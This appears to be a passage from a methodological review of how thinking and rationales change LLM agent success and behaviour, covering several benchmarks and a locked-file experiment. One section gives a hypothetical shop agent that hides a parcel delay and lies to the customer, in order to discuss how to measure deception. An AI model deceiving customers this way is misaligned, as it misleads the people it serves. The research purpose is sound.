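The retail tasks have a simpler policy, and Anthropic used no special prompt for them. The success rate was 78.3% at baseline, 81.2% with the tool and 77.0% with the thinking mode. Anthropic concludes from the airline and retail results that thinking helps most with hard policies, provided the model gets examples of how to think. The results fit this, but only the airline tasks had the prompt, so we can't tell whether the prompt would have helped less in retail.

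Anthropic's result on software issues is much smaller but better measured. Anthropic compared 30 runs with the tool to 144 without it and found that performance was 1.6% higher with the tool. The reported t statistic of 6.71 implies a standard error of about 0.24 on the same scale. A single pair of runs would have been unlikely to reveal a difference that small, given how much coding agents vary from run to run.

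The post also lists cases where the tool brings no improvement: a single tool call, several calls in parallel, and simple instructions with few constraints. It attributes these to Anthropic's experience but gives no figures. A later note at the top of the page recommends the thinking mode instead in most cases, because that mode has since improved. *Thinking Is Not Telling* also found no consistent benefit, which is a further reason for caution.

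### Combining constraints

The results so far fit the idea that thinking helps most when an agent has to satisfy many conditions at once. The best evidence comes from the coupons in *ComboShoppingBench*. Agents chose the best combination less often as it included more coupons, but the decline was much smaller with thinking. Across all 11 agents, thinking raised the share of optimal choices from 68% to 83%. Most of the improvement came from coupons that exclude one another. With thinking, agents picked the wrong one in 8% of cases instead of 15%, and overlooked a whole group in 7% instead of 15%.

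Li and colleagues compared the effect at different levels of difficulty, which partly tests this explanation. But they did not vary the number of coupons for the same basket, and tasks with larger best combinations may differ in other ways, such as having more products. Adding coupons one at a time to a fixed basket would be a cleaner test.

The scoring also makes the benefit of thinking look larger, because small gains on each of about 11 requirements compound, as do small gains on each step of a rollout. In *ToolSearcher*, where thinking did not help, the average request needs only 2.35 tool calls, and partial answers earn credit in the F1 score.

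*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) proposes a similar division, based on tests with single questions rather than agents. It compares separate "thinking" and "instruct" models. The thinking models were more accurate on four of six benchmarks but less accurate on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading. The preprint suggests that thinking helps with step-by-step computation and can hurt when a question mainly rewards recognising a pattern. This interpretation came after the results, and with only six benchmarks, many other divisions would also fit.

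The number of constraints can't be the whole explanation, because all 11 shopping agents had the same tasks and the change with thinking still ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 47.

### Token limits

The limit on thinking tokens is the only condition that researchers have varied directly while holding the model and tasks fixed. *Sanzaru*, an October 2026 preprint, tests teams of agents that have different information and must communicate to deal with a simulated bomb. It ran Qwen-3.8-Flash on the same 216 episodes with thinking off, with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking, and with no cap. In the harder episodes, the bomb changes and several actions have to stay correct.

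| Thinking | Success, all episodes | Success, harder episodes | Teams that never acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 20.4% | 8.3% | 71 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 30.6% | 12.5% | 36 |
| No cap | 59.7% | 50.0% | 51 |

A test of only the first two settings would have shown a gain of about 10 points, but the gain without the cap was 39 points. On the harder episodes, capped agents gained 4 points and uncapped agents gained 42.

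With the cap, fewer teams ran out of time than with thinking off (41 instead of 75), but slightly more took a wrong action (109 instead of 97). Short thinking got more teams to act, and the success rate among teams that did not run out of time rose from 31% to 38%. With no cap, 87 episodes failed. If the 51 teams that never acted are among them, at most 36 failed through wrong actions. The cap may have lowered success by cutting off thoughts before they reached a conclusion, or the model may have needed more tokens to solve the problem. Counting the truncated thoughts would help to distinguish these explanations.

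A limit on response length might also explain the results of Qwen3.6-27B in *ToolSearcher*. With thinking, its precision, recall and share of exact lists each fell to between 51% and 60% of their values without thinking. All three would drop by similar proportions if the model gave no list on around four requests in ten, whereas searching too broadly should have lowered precision more than recall. The preprint limits responses to 30,000 tokens in its evaluations, and long thoughts before several searches could use that up. This is speculation, but counting the empty answers and rerunning those requests with a higher limit would be an easy check.

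## Changes in behaviour that success rates miss

An agent can succeed about as often with a rationale as without one and still act very differently. The shopping agents, for example, mostly used their calculator less when thinking was turned on, whether their success rate rose or fell.

A change in behaviour can also help on some tasks and hurt on others, so that its effects mostly cancel out in the average. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, an October 2026 preprint, Zhang, Wan and colleagues asked agents factual questions and gave them a search tool that the researchers could make fail. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 44.8% to 47.7%. The table breaks these figures down by what the tool did.

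| Search tool | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Never worked | 0.7% | 29.7% |
| Failed from the third result onwards | 48.7% | 54.3% |
| Failed once, then worked | 55.3% | 53.3% |
| Failed twice, then worked | 53.7% | 49.3% |
| Failed three times, then worked | 50.0% | 43.7% |
| Always worked | 60.3% | 56.0% |

With 300 questions in each row, chance could explain any one of the smaller differences. The 29-point gain in the first row is far too large to be chance, and it accounts for the whole improvement. Across the other five rows, thinking lowered the average by about 2 points. The overall result therefore depends on how often the tool breaks permanently, a rate the researchers chose. They had to look at when the agent stopped searching to find out why thinking had such different effects.

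### Measuring what changed

The simplest behavioural measure is the share of decisions on which an agent takes the same action with and without a rationale. Measuring this requires saved decision points and, as with a success rate, a baseline from repeated runs of one condition.

If the agent makes each decision many times, an experimenter can compare whole distributions of actions. Let $P_1(a)$ and $P_0(a)$ be the probabilities of action $a$ with and without a rationale. The total variation distance between them is

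$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|P_1(a) - P_0(a)\right|$$

Suppose the file-tidying agent, acting directly, checks for a lock 60% of the time, asks the user 30% and moves the file 10%. With a rationale, it checks 30% of the time, asks 60% and still moves the file 10%. If checking and asking are both acceptable, its success rate is 90% in both conditions. The distance between the two distributions is 0.3, so at least 30% of its choices changed.

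This distance is never negative, so noise pushes the estimate upwards. With two equally likely actions and 20 samples per condition, the estimate averages about 0.13 even if the rationale has no effect. Experimenters can check for this bias by measuring the distance between two batches of samples from the same condition.

Both measures depend on what counts as the same action. Two taps on a phone screen can land on different pixels of one button, and two search queries can differ in wording but mean the same thing. If an experimenter counts every such difference, a rationale will seem to change more decisions than it does.

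Counts of tool calls and steps are hard to interpret because an agent that takes fewer steps may have worked efficiently or given up. Counting steps only on solved tasks does not fix this, because the agent solves different tasks with and without the rationale. Comparing steps on tasks that the agent solved in both conditions is fairer, but it leaves out the tasks on which the rationale changed the outcome.

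For stopping, the usual measure is the hazard, which is the chance that an agent stops at step $t$ if it has not stopped already:

$$h(t) = P(\text{stops at } t \mid \text{still running before } t)$$

If 40 of 100 runs stop at the first step and 30 of the remaining 60 stop at the second, the hazard (the share of remaining runs that stop at a given step) rises from 40% to 50%, even though fewer runs stopped. The hazard counts each run at every step it reaches, including runs that never stop. Calculating an average stopping time would mean leaving those runs out or treating them as if they had stopped at the limit.

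Experimenters can count rule violations per attempt or per rollout. One rate can rise while the other falls, because a rationale can also change how many attempts an agent makes.

### Variation between rationales and within one

An agent that writes a rationale can vary its action in two ways. It may write a different rationale, or it may write the same rationale and then choose a different action. Let $p(r) = \pi(a \mid x, r)$ be the chance of action $a$ after rationale $r$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p(r)$ over the rationales the model writes in context $x$. The variance in whether the agent takes the action splits into two parts:

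$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{Var}_r\left[p(r)\right] + E_r\left[p(r)\left(1-p(r)\right)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the variance between rationales, and the second is the average variance within one rationale.

In an invented example, half the rationales give an action a 0.9 chance and the other half give it 0.1. The average chance is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each $p(r)$ is 0.4 away from the average, so the variance between rationales is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance within each rationale is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So 64% of the variance (0.16/0.25) lies between rationales.

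To estimate this share, an experimenter samples several rationales in one context and then several actions after each. Pairs of actions give a convenient formula. Let $D_{\text{same}}$ be how often two actions disagree when they follow the same rationale, and $D_{\text{new}}$ how often they disagree when each follows its own freshly written rationale. Then

$$\text{share between rationales} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{new}}}$$

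In the example, this is 1 − 0.18/0.50, or 64% again. The formula also works with more than two possible actions. A cruder method takes the variance of the rates at which each rationale led to the action. With five sampled actions per rationale, sampling noise would add 0.09/5 to the variance between rationales, raising the estimated share to 71%.

When the context is fixed, the rationales differ only in their text, so a large share of variance between rationales shows that the text affects the action. It does not show what the agent would do without a rationale. The agent in the example takes the action half the time on average, and it might also do so half the time when acting directly. Comparing its behaviour with and without a rationale would then show no difference. Conversely, if an agent takes an action 20% of the time without a rationale and 90% of the time whichever rationale it writes,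 the effect is 70 percentage points but the variance between rationales is zero.

### Choosing where to tap on a phone

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, used related measures on agents that operate phone apps. At each step of a recorded task, the agent sees the screen and the steps so far, then taps, scrolls or types. An action is correct if it matches the recorded one. This is a fixed-history comparison because the recording supplies the history.

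Four of the models have a thinking mode that the researchers could switch off. Across these four models and six test settings, thinking lowered the share of exact matches in 21 of 24 comparisons. The three exceptions were all on CAGUI, a set of tasks in Chinese apps. The largest drop was on a set of tasks that often involve several apps, where a version of MiMo-VL-7B matched 70.3% of the actions with thinking off and 56.6% with it on.

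Recorded histories might put a thinking agent at a disadvantage, because they lack the rationales it would have written earlier. Qu and colleagues tested this by adding the model's own reasoning to the history for each earlier step it had got right. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B was 5.4 points behind the instruct version with the original histories and 5.5 points behind with the new ones, so missing rationales do not seem to have caused the gap. The gap does not isolate the effect of thinking, however, because the two versions were trained separately.

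The researchers then sampled 512 actions under each condition at each of 3,438 steps. They grouped taps that landed close together, so that two taps on one button usually counted as the same decision. A much smaller grouping distance would have split single buttons into several "decisions", raising the average number of distinct decisions per step from 3.0 to 8.3. On crowded screens, the chosen distance sometimes merged neighbouring buttons. Moderate changes to the distance did not alter the main pattern.

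They defined decision diversity as the entropy of the resulting distribution, where $p_k$ is the share of samples that chose decision $k$:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The value $e^H$ can be read as an effective number of decisions. It is 2 if the agent splits its choices evenly between two buttons and about 1.4 if it splits them 90 to 10. Decision stability is the share of samples that match the recorded action. An agent that always taps the same wrong button has low diversity and zero stability.

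Thinking usually increased diversity, and when it did, the agent in most cases also became less likely to choose the recorded action. For GUI-Owl-7B, diversity and stability both changed on 699 steps. Diversity rose on 570 of these, and stability fell on 362 of the 570. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, both changed on 1,334 steps. Diversity rose on 1,181 of these, and stability fell on 832 of the 1,181.

Stability rose mainly on steps where the agent had been unreliable without thinking, and fell mainly on steps where it had been reliable. With a single attempt per step, the losses outweighed the gains. When a step counted as solved if any of several attempts matched, the thinking mode caught up, and it was ahead when eight attempts were allowed.

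A small invented example shows how this reversal can happen. If an agent gets a step right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is right is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose that, without thinking, an agent always gets one step right and another wrong. It averages 50%, however many attempts it makes. With thinking, its chances of getting the two steps right are 80% and 10%, so it averages 45% on one attempt. Over eight attempts, it almost certainly gets the first step right at least once and has a 57% chance of getting the second right at least once, so the average chance across the two steps is 78%.

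Qu and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives the agent more workable actions but makes it choose each one less consistently. Their results fit this, but extra randomness could produce much the same pattern. It would tend to hurt on steps the agent reliably gets right, where there is little room to improve, and help on steps it often gets wrong. The two Qwen versions ran at the same temperature, which removes one source of extra randomness, but a long rationale still involves many more random draws than a short action. A stronger control would raise the temperature of the agent without thinking until its choices were equally diverse. If the thinking agent still did better over eight attempts, it would be finding better actions rather than just trying a wider range.

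A tap that differs from the recording counts as an error even if it would have completed the task by another route, so some of the lost stability may be harmless. The eight-attempt standard is too lenient, because someone would have to pick out the right attempt, and on a real phone the first wrong tap might send a message that the user can't take back.

### How much one rationale leaves open

Qu and colleagues added a condition that kept one rationale fixed and resampled the action. On most steps, the actions concentrated heavily on a single decision, so the spread in the thinking mode must have come mostly from differences between rationales.

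One likely reason is that these rationales tend to name the action. The UI-TARS prompt includes an instruction to end the thought with a sentence giving the next action and its target, and a sample rationale from GUI-Owl ends with an instruction to press Enter. Such a sentence leaves the model little to decide. The result shows that the action usually follows the whole rationale, but this may be due to the last sentence rather than the reasoning before it.

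GUI-Owl's actions did not always match its rationales. To find mismatches, the researchers had three other models repeatedly choose an action from the same rationale and took the majority choice. About a quarter of 10,000 actions differed from the majority choice. Of these mismatched actions, 18% matched the recording, compared with 74% of the actions that agreed with the majority. Among 108 mismatches the researchers examined, the most common problem was the wrong type of action, such as scrolling when the rationale called for a tap. The method was right about 90% of the time on examples with known answers, so the counts are approximate. A confusing screen can also lead to both mismatches and wrong actions, which may explain the link between them.

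*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (Kang, Diao and colleagues, 2026) found considerably more variation after a fixed rationale. Its agents answer questions about images and can write code, search the web or zoom in. The researchers kept the text before a tool call fixed and sampled the call 16 times. Another model then grouped the calls by purpose. On average, the calls fell into 2.9 to 3.4 groups, depending on the tool. All 16 calls fell into one group for only about 30% of the rationales.

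These results do not necessarily conflict with the phone study. Kang and colleagues took their rationales from runs that had failed, and these may have been unusually vague. An agent that decides to search the web must also choose a query, but one that decides to press Enter has almost nothing left to choose. The number of groups is also a poor guide to their sizes. If 16 calls split 14, 1 and 1, the effective number of decisions is 1.6, while a split of 6, 5 and 5 gives 3.0.

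### When to stop searching

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, each question draws on two Wikipedia paragraphs. The agent can search, look up a word or give its answer, with a limit of eight actions. When the tool fails, it returns a paragraph from a different question. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful. This exchange was kept out of the original conversation, so it could not affect the run.

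When the tool never worked, the agents called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but this rarely made them stop. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B judged five results in a row useless on 292 questions and answered at that point on only one of them. It mostly continued until it ran out of actions.

The prompt also asked for a short line of reasoning before each action, and the agents often wrote that the search result did not help. After five such statements in a row, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 287 questions. The rationale contained an apparently good reason to stop, but the next action was usually another search. Stopping would often have led to a correct answer, because the model may know the answer from its training. After judging five results useless, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only one of 284 questions, but when the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it was right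 on 114.

The researchers tested the thinking mode in most detail on Qwen3-32B, with 300 questions and four of the tool conditions. Every run included the short line of reasoning, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a thinking block to that line. The basic prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions. In a second prompt, the researchers gave the limit, said that a missing answer would count as wrong, and allowed the agent to answer from memory.

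| Prompt | Thinking | Correct answers | Gave an answer when the tool never worked | Median action at which it did so | Answered too early* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 46.4% | 11% | 6th | 2% |
| Basic | On | 54.0% | 97% | 3rd | 47% |
| Limit stated | Off | 57.6% | 99% | 6th | 11% |
| Limit stated | On | 52.5% | 100% | 3rd | 77% |

*Before seeing any real result, when the tool recovered after two failures.

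Thinking raised success by 7.6 points with the basic prompt (95% interval 3.8 to 11.2) but lowered it by 5.1 points with the prompt that included the limit (1.8 to 8.3). Neither interval includes zero, so a study that used only one of these prompts could have found a clear gain or a clear loss, depending on the prompt.

The stopping data suggest why. With the basic prompt and thinking off, the agent usually failed to give any answer when the tool was broken, which guaranteed a wrong result. Thinking and the second prompt each made it answer. Thinking therefore had little left to fix when the second prompt was used, but it still made the agent stop too early when the tool was about to recover. Qwen3-8B's results in the first table of this section fit this explanation, with a large gain when the tool never worked and smaller losses when it recovered.

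Stopping earlier is not the same as responding to evidence. When a tool fails from the start, the number of useless results grows with every step, so an agent that simply stops at the third action would seem to be reacting to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare histories of the same length:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answers} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answers} \mid \text{last result useless, an earlier one useful})$$

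Here "useful" and "useless" are the agent's own judgments. An agent that gives up because of a long run of useless results should have a positive $\Delta$, while one that stops based only on how long it has been running should have a $\Delta$ of zero. A negative value can be sensible, since an agent that has already found something useful has more to base an answer on.

With the basic prompt, $\Delta$ was −0.07 with thinking off (−0.10 to −0.04) and +0.01 with it on (−0.18 to 0.17). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thinking mode makes the agent stop earlier regardless of the evidence. The earlier stopping is very well supported. It is less certain that the agent stops regardless of the evidence, because thinking runs often ended before the steps that $\Delta$ compares, and the interval is wide enough to include a substantial response to evidence. With the limit stated and thinking on,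 $\Delta$ was +0.25 (−0.01 to 0.50).

The success column is enough for a user who only wants correct answers, but a developer who doesn't know how often the tool will fail also needs the stopping measures. An agent that always gives up at the third action will do well with a tool that has broken permanently and badly with one that recovers after a few seconds.

### Temptation

In the studies discussed so far, a recorded action or a known answer determines which choice is correct. Other experiments give agents choices that reasonable people could disagree about, so researchers have to set a standard before they can call a change an improvement.

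*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), a September preprint, adapts the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waits or eats its marshmallow, and eating ends the run. The reward is 1 for eating and 2 for waiting to the end. The researchers ran eight models 84,540 times and counted eating early as a failure.

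The agents also had a tool for asking themselves questions. The instructions required them to use it in half the experimental conditions and made it optional in the other half. Agents wrote a thought in both cases, so the experiment tests the effect of requiring extra deliberation, not of having a rationale.

Compulsory questioning slightly increased failure. Bogdanov and colleagues modelled the hazard at each step, adjusting for the step number, the type of agent and the other conditions. The odds ratio for compulsory against optional questioning was 1.10. An agent that had not yet eaten therefore had 10% higher odds of eating at the next step (the probability of eating divided by the probability of not eating) when questioning was compulsory than when it was optional.

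Compulsory questioning had a small effect, with an odds ratio of 1.10. If agents had a 1% chance of eating at each step, that would raise the share who eat within 20 steps from about 18.2% to 19.8%. Telling an agent that it was a child instead of an adult had an odds ratio of 8.65. The researchers give a p-value below 0.001 for compulsory questioning, but they describe an ordinary regression on individual steps, which assumes that the steps are independent. In half the conditions, agents could see what the others had done, so their choices were not independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

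The agents' stated reasons were more prudent under compulsory questioning than under optional questioning. Another language model sorted the final thoughts of agents that ate early into seven categories, and two of the researchers checked a sample. With compulsory questioning, the share of these thoughts that weighed costs and benefits rose from 32.6% to 36.1%, and the share that mainly expressed a craving fell from 39.4% to 35.6%. Someone who read only the rationales might think compulsory questioning had made the agents more careful, but they gave in slightly more often.

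The comparison of reasons includes only agents that ate, and the extra questioning may have changed which agents ate as well as how they explained themselves. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that requiring agents to deliberate kept their attention on the temptation. The instruction's wording might also have prompted agents to reconsider a decision to wait, because it told them that they must use tools to validate their decisions.

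Seeing other agents' choices had almost no effect on whether an agent ate (odds ratio 0.99), but it changed the reasons agents gave. Among agents that ate, 5.0% cited the behaviour of others when they could see it, and none did when they were alone. Agents that were alone wrote about fatigue or boredom more often (13.4% of cases against 7.7%).

Judged by payoff, eating early is a failure, because waiting earns twice as much and carries no risk. But the rules allow an agent to eat at any time. Some agents also had instructions to play a child who craves marshmallows, and such an agent might be following its instructions well when it eats. Payoff is a reasonable standard for comparing the two questioning conditions, because the same roles appear in both, but it is less suitable for deciding whether an agent in a particular role behaved correctly.

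### Cooperation and deception

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) studies cooperation games, in which a player's own payoff and the group's total payoff are two conflicting standards. A common type is the public goods game. Suppose four players each have 100 points and can put them into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200. If one player keeps the 100 points while the other three contribute, that player ends with 250 and the others with 150 each. Keeping the points earns that player 50 more but lowers the group's total by 100.

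A rationale that makes an agent contribute less improves the agent's own result and harms the group's. Calling this change "better reasoning" assumes that the agent should maximise its own points. An experimenter can avoid that assumption by reporting the contribution rate, the agent's payoff and the group's payoff separately. When the same players meet repeatedly, the others may respond to an agent that contributes less at first, so it could end up with fewer points itself.

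Comparing a model with itself, with and without a rationale, is especially important in these games. A separate reasoning model may have been trained differently in how to treat people, which could make it contribute less even if writing a rationale doesn't affect its choice.

Deception is harder to compare between conditions, because the rationale can be part of the evidence. For example, an agent that handles a shop's customer messages might know that a parcel is late. If it writes "I'll hide the delay so the customer doesn't cancel" and then tells the customer that the parcel is on time, a reader can be fairly confident that it is lying. Without the rationale, the same message might look like a mistake. An experimenter could therefore count fewer deliberate lies in the condition without rationales, even if the agent sends the same messages in both.

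A fairer measure is how often the agent sends a false message when the correct information is in its context. This measure counts honest mistakes as well as lies, but the experimenter can apply it equally to both conditions. A control in which the agent has no reason to lie, such as an order that the customer can no longer cancel, would help to separate mistakes from lies. If the agent sends false messages as often in the control, they are more likely to be mistakes. The experimenter could then test whether the rationale changes the difference in the rate of false messages between the two situations.

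## Computation, content or memory: the locked-file experiment

Comparing an agent's success and behaviour with and without a rationale can show that the rationale matters, but not what it contributes. Mouseli and Moayedi designed their file task to separate the rationale's possible roles as computation, notes and commentary. In their October 2026 preprint, they tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with thinking on and off.

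### The task

The agent manages three log files and a report. Each file is in one of two folders, /logs or /archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It gives one command per turn, for at most eight turns. Checking whether a file is locked uses one of these turns.

The first message lists whether each file is locked or unlocked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on a random file, and the agent sees a message naming the file but not its new state. If beta.log starts locked and the job switches it twice, it is locked again, and the agent has to work this out or check. All these messages and the agent's own commands stay in the context in every condition, so the agent always has enough information to work out which files are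 locked.

The main measure is the violation rate. An eligible attempt is a command to move or delete a file that is still in /logs, and a violation is an eligible attempt on a locked file. The command fails, but it still counts:

$$V = \frac{\text{violations}}{\text{eligible attempts}}$$

With thinking off, the researchers also prefilled the tag that opens the command, which left no room for leakage before the action.

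### Writing a rationale and keeping it

The experiment varies whether the agent writes a rationale in its current reply and how much of its earlier replies it can still see. The earlier replies contain commands, rationales and often a short visible note, such as "beta.log is unlocked". The table gives violation rates from 500 episodes per condition for Qwen3-8B and 300 for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Rationale now | Kept from earlier replies | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
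|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands and notes | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Yes | Commands, notes and rationales | 1.4% | 3.4% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of writing a rationale, because neither agent can see any earlier ones. For Qwen3-8B, writing one cut the rate by 20.9 points. The second and fourth rows isolate the effect of retention, which cut the rate by a further 0.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Mouseli and Moayedi put the effect of retention at no more than 7.6% of the effect of writing, with 95% confidence. For Qwen3.5-9B, the effects of writing and retention were 10.4 and 1.4 points, and the same bound was 44%, so the evidence that memory contributes little is much weaker for that model.

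Agents with a rationale completed the whole task more often, so they did not avoid violations by doing less. Qwen3-8B completed it in 76% of episodes with a rationale and 44% without one. Qwen3.5-9B's completion rate rose from 35% to 53% with a rationale. Retention raised it further to 65%, mainly because the agent more often left the report locked at the end. Violation counts alone would not have shown this benefit of retention.

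Much of the computation in the rationale seems to consist of applying a known fact to the choice of command, rather than keeping track of the switches. When Qwen3-8B acted without a rationale, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file that the context explicitly described as locked and that no later message had switched, so the agent had nothing to work out about those locks. It made no violations before the first switch. The messages may therefore have disturbed its use of facts that had not changed, though the researchers did not test this.

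Keeping earlier text in context helped more when the agent wrote no new rationale. The researchers took 400 decisions per model from runs that had retained everything, then rebuilt each context with less of the earlier text. Without a new rationale, seeing everything instead of only past commands cut violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. The short visible notes alone gave nearly all of this improvement. Part of the improvement came from caution. Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 permitted moves of log files with everything retained, compared with 67 when it wrote a new rationale and saw none of the old ones.

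Keeping old rationales also helped in longer episodes. With sixteen turns and seven switches, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without a rationale, 4.6% with a new rationale at each step, and 1.7% when it also kept the old ones. The difference between the last two rates is 2.8 points after rounding (95% interval 0.6 to 5.1). Task success rose from 66.7% to 74.7%. Keeping only the visible notes made no clear difference.

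Even in the short episodes, Qwen3-8B wrote less reasoning when it had retained rationales, about 3,600 characters per turn compared with 8,300 without them, at a similar violation rate. The retained rationales may have replaced some of the new reasoning.

Deleting old rationales can also stop a model from writing new ones. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B its history as plain text instead of in chat format, and that history contained only commands, the model wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning on 87% of turns, compared with 13% when it could see its old rationales. Its violation rate was 17.7% with only commands and 7.6% with the old rationales. The model had mostly copied a pattern of not reasoning, so this difference should not be mistaken for a benefit of memory. Tests of retention therefore also need to count the new rationales.

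### When a correct note goes out of date

A note records what was true when the agent wrote it. To see what happens when the facts change, the researchers looked for decisions where an earlier note correctly stated the lock on a log file. They compared the same history with and without a new message saying that the job had switched this file. In most cases they added the message themselves.

The table shows how often the agent moved the file when its note said "unlocked", with 75 cases per row. Every move in the last column is a violation, because the switch has locked the file.

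| Model | Rationale now | Notes kept | Moves, no switch | Moves, after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | No | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | Yes | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Yes | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | No | 32 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | Yes | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | Yes | 40 | 1 |

Qwen3-8B made 31 forbidden moves when its note was out of date, compared with 10 when it had no note. While the notes were still correct, they led the agent to move more of the files it was supposed to move.

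Another 75 cases per model cover the opposite change, where the note says "locked" and the switch unlocks the file. The researchers combine both directions in a measure of how far the action follows the change. It is the drop in the share of cases with a move after a locking switch, averaged with the rise after an unlocking switch. When the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B's moves rose from 3 to 9 with notes alone, and from 0 to 19 with notes and a new rationale. This gives

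$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{36-31}{75}+\frac{9-3}{75}\right)=0.07, \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{52-21}{75}+\frac{19-0}{75}\right)=0.33$$

A value of 1 would mean that the agent always moved the file when it was unlocked and never when it was locked. For Qwen3.5-9B, a new rationale raised the value from 0.11 to 0.31. The new rationale also made the action more responsive to whether the file was locked when the agent had no notes, so the rationale did more than correct the notes.

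One of the researchers read the 21 rationales after which Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file. In all 21, the agent concluded that the file was unlocked, and the job had switched the same file earlier. In 11 of them, it mentioned that the file had been switched "again". The agent seemed to confuse the new message with the old one, so the researchers numbered the messages and told the agent that each described a separate event. In a fresh run of both wordings, the agent made 26 forbidden moves with the original wording and 13 with the new one. The new wording had no clear effect when the agent wrote no rationale.

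### Different text before the same decision

A rationale contains many tokens, fluent language about the task, claims about the locks, and a plan. To separate their effects, the researchers took 400 saved decisions per model and changed only the text immediately before the command. The table gives violations out of eligible attempts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
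| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Filler | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Rationale from another history | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The agent's own rationale | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The filler was a row of dots, one for each token in the agent's own rationale. For Qwen3-8B, this usually meant well over a thousand dots. Unlike the placebo phrases in ReAct's example prompts, the dots came directly before the action. They did not help, which rules out length alone as the explanation for these models on this task. However, the filler matches the rationale only in number of tokens, not in number of sequential steps, because the dots give the model no written result to build on.

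A rationale from another history is a stricter control for style. It is fluent, discusses the same kind of files and may end with a sensible plan, but its facts come from another episode. It did not lower the violation rate per attempt for either model, so generally careful language can't account for the benefit. However, it can mislead the agent about the locks, so it is not a neutral placebo. This probably explains the 82% for Qwen3-8B, although that figure rests on only 28 attempts.

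The table of locks tests whether the agent only needs to know the current state. It lowered the violation rate per attempt, but far less than the agent's own rationale did. With Qwen3-8B, the number of violations rose from 21 to 32 because the agent checked locks less (18 times instead of 155) and tried to move files more (148 times instead of 79). It often moved a file that the table listed as locked.

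This result is consistent with the violations on files whose locks had never changed. Knowing that a file was locked was not enough to make the agent respect the lock. But the table appeared after an empty thinking block, in a format the model had not produced itself. A correct table inside the thinking block, or in a message from the file system, might have worked better.

An analysis of the visible notes suggests that the table lacked plans, which seem to have been more useful to Qwen3.5-9B than facts. The researchers kept only some of the sentences in old notes and had the agent act without a new rationale. It made 39 violations in 400 decisions with no notes, 24 with only the sentences that stated a lock, and 13 with only the sentences that contained action words such as "move" or "check". Repeating the word "Noted." reduced the count to 26, about as much as the statements of fact did.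 The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-8B. The categories are rough because a program sorted the sentences by keyword, and some "action" sentences also contained a lock.

### Filler in other models

Some models can use filler to do useful computation. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers to decide whether any three items in a list sum to zero. Each item is a short row of digits, and the sums ignore multiples of ten. The models solved the problem perfectly with dots before the answer but failed without the dots, even after five times as much training.

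The models learned to use the dots only from training examples that wrote out the sum of every pair. A network can calculate those sums in parallel, one at each dot, and then search for a third item that completes a pair. Training on examples in which each step depended on the last did not teach the models to use the dots. At the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on ordinary questions when given filler.

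Some larger models now gain from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, July 2026 preprint) found that filler raised accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. A very large Qwen3 model gained only slightly on one task and not at all on addition. The null result for filler in the locked-file task therefore can't be assumed to hold for all models. A network could in principle count a lock's switches in parallel, so a larger model might manage it while processing a row of dots.

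### Swapping the rationale

If the agent's own rationale works because of its content, a rationale with a different conclusion should lead to a different action. To test this, the researchers made pairs of histories that differ only in the first message, which describes a log file as locked in one version and unlocked in the other. Nothing later in the history mentions the lock. The model wrote a rationale for each version, and the researchers then swapped the two rationales.

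With its own rationale, Qwen3-8B never moved the file in the locked version and moved it in 45 of 114 unlocked versions. With the rationale written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. With that rationale, Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs and the unlocked file in the same number. Changing the history while keeping the rationale fixed changed the decision to move the file in at most two pairs.

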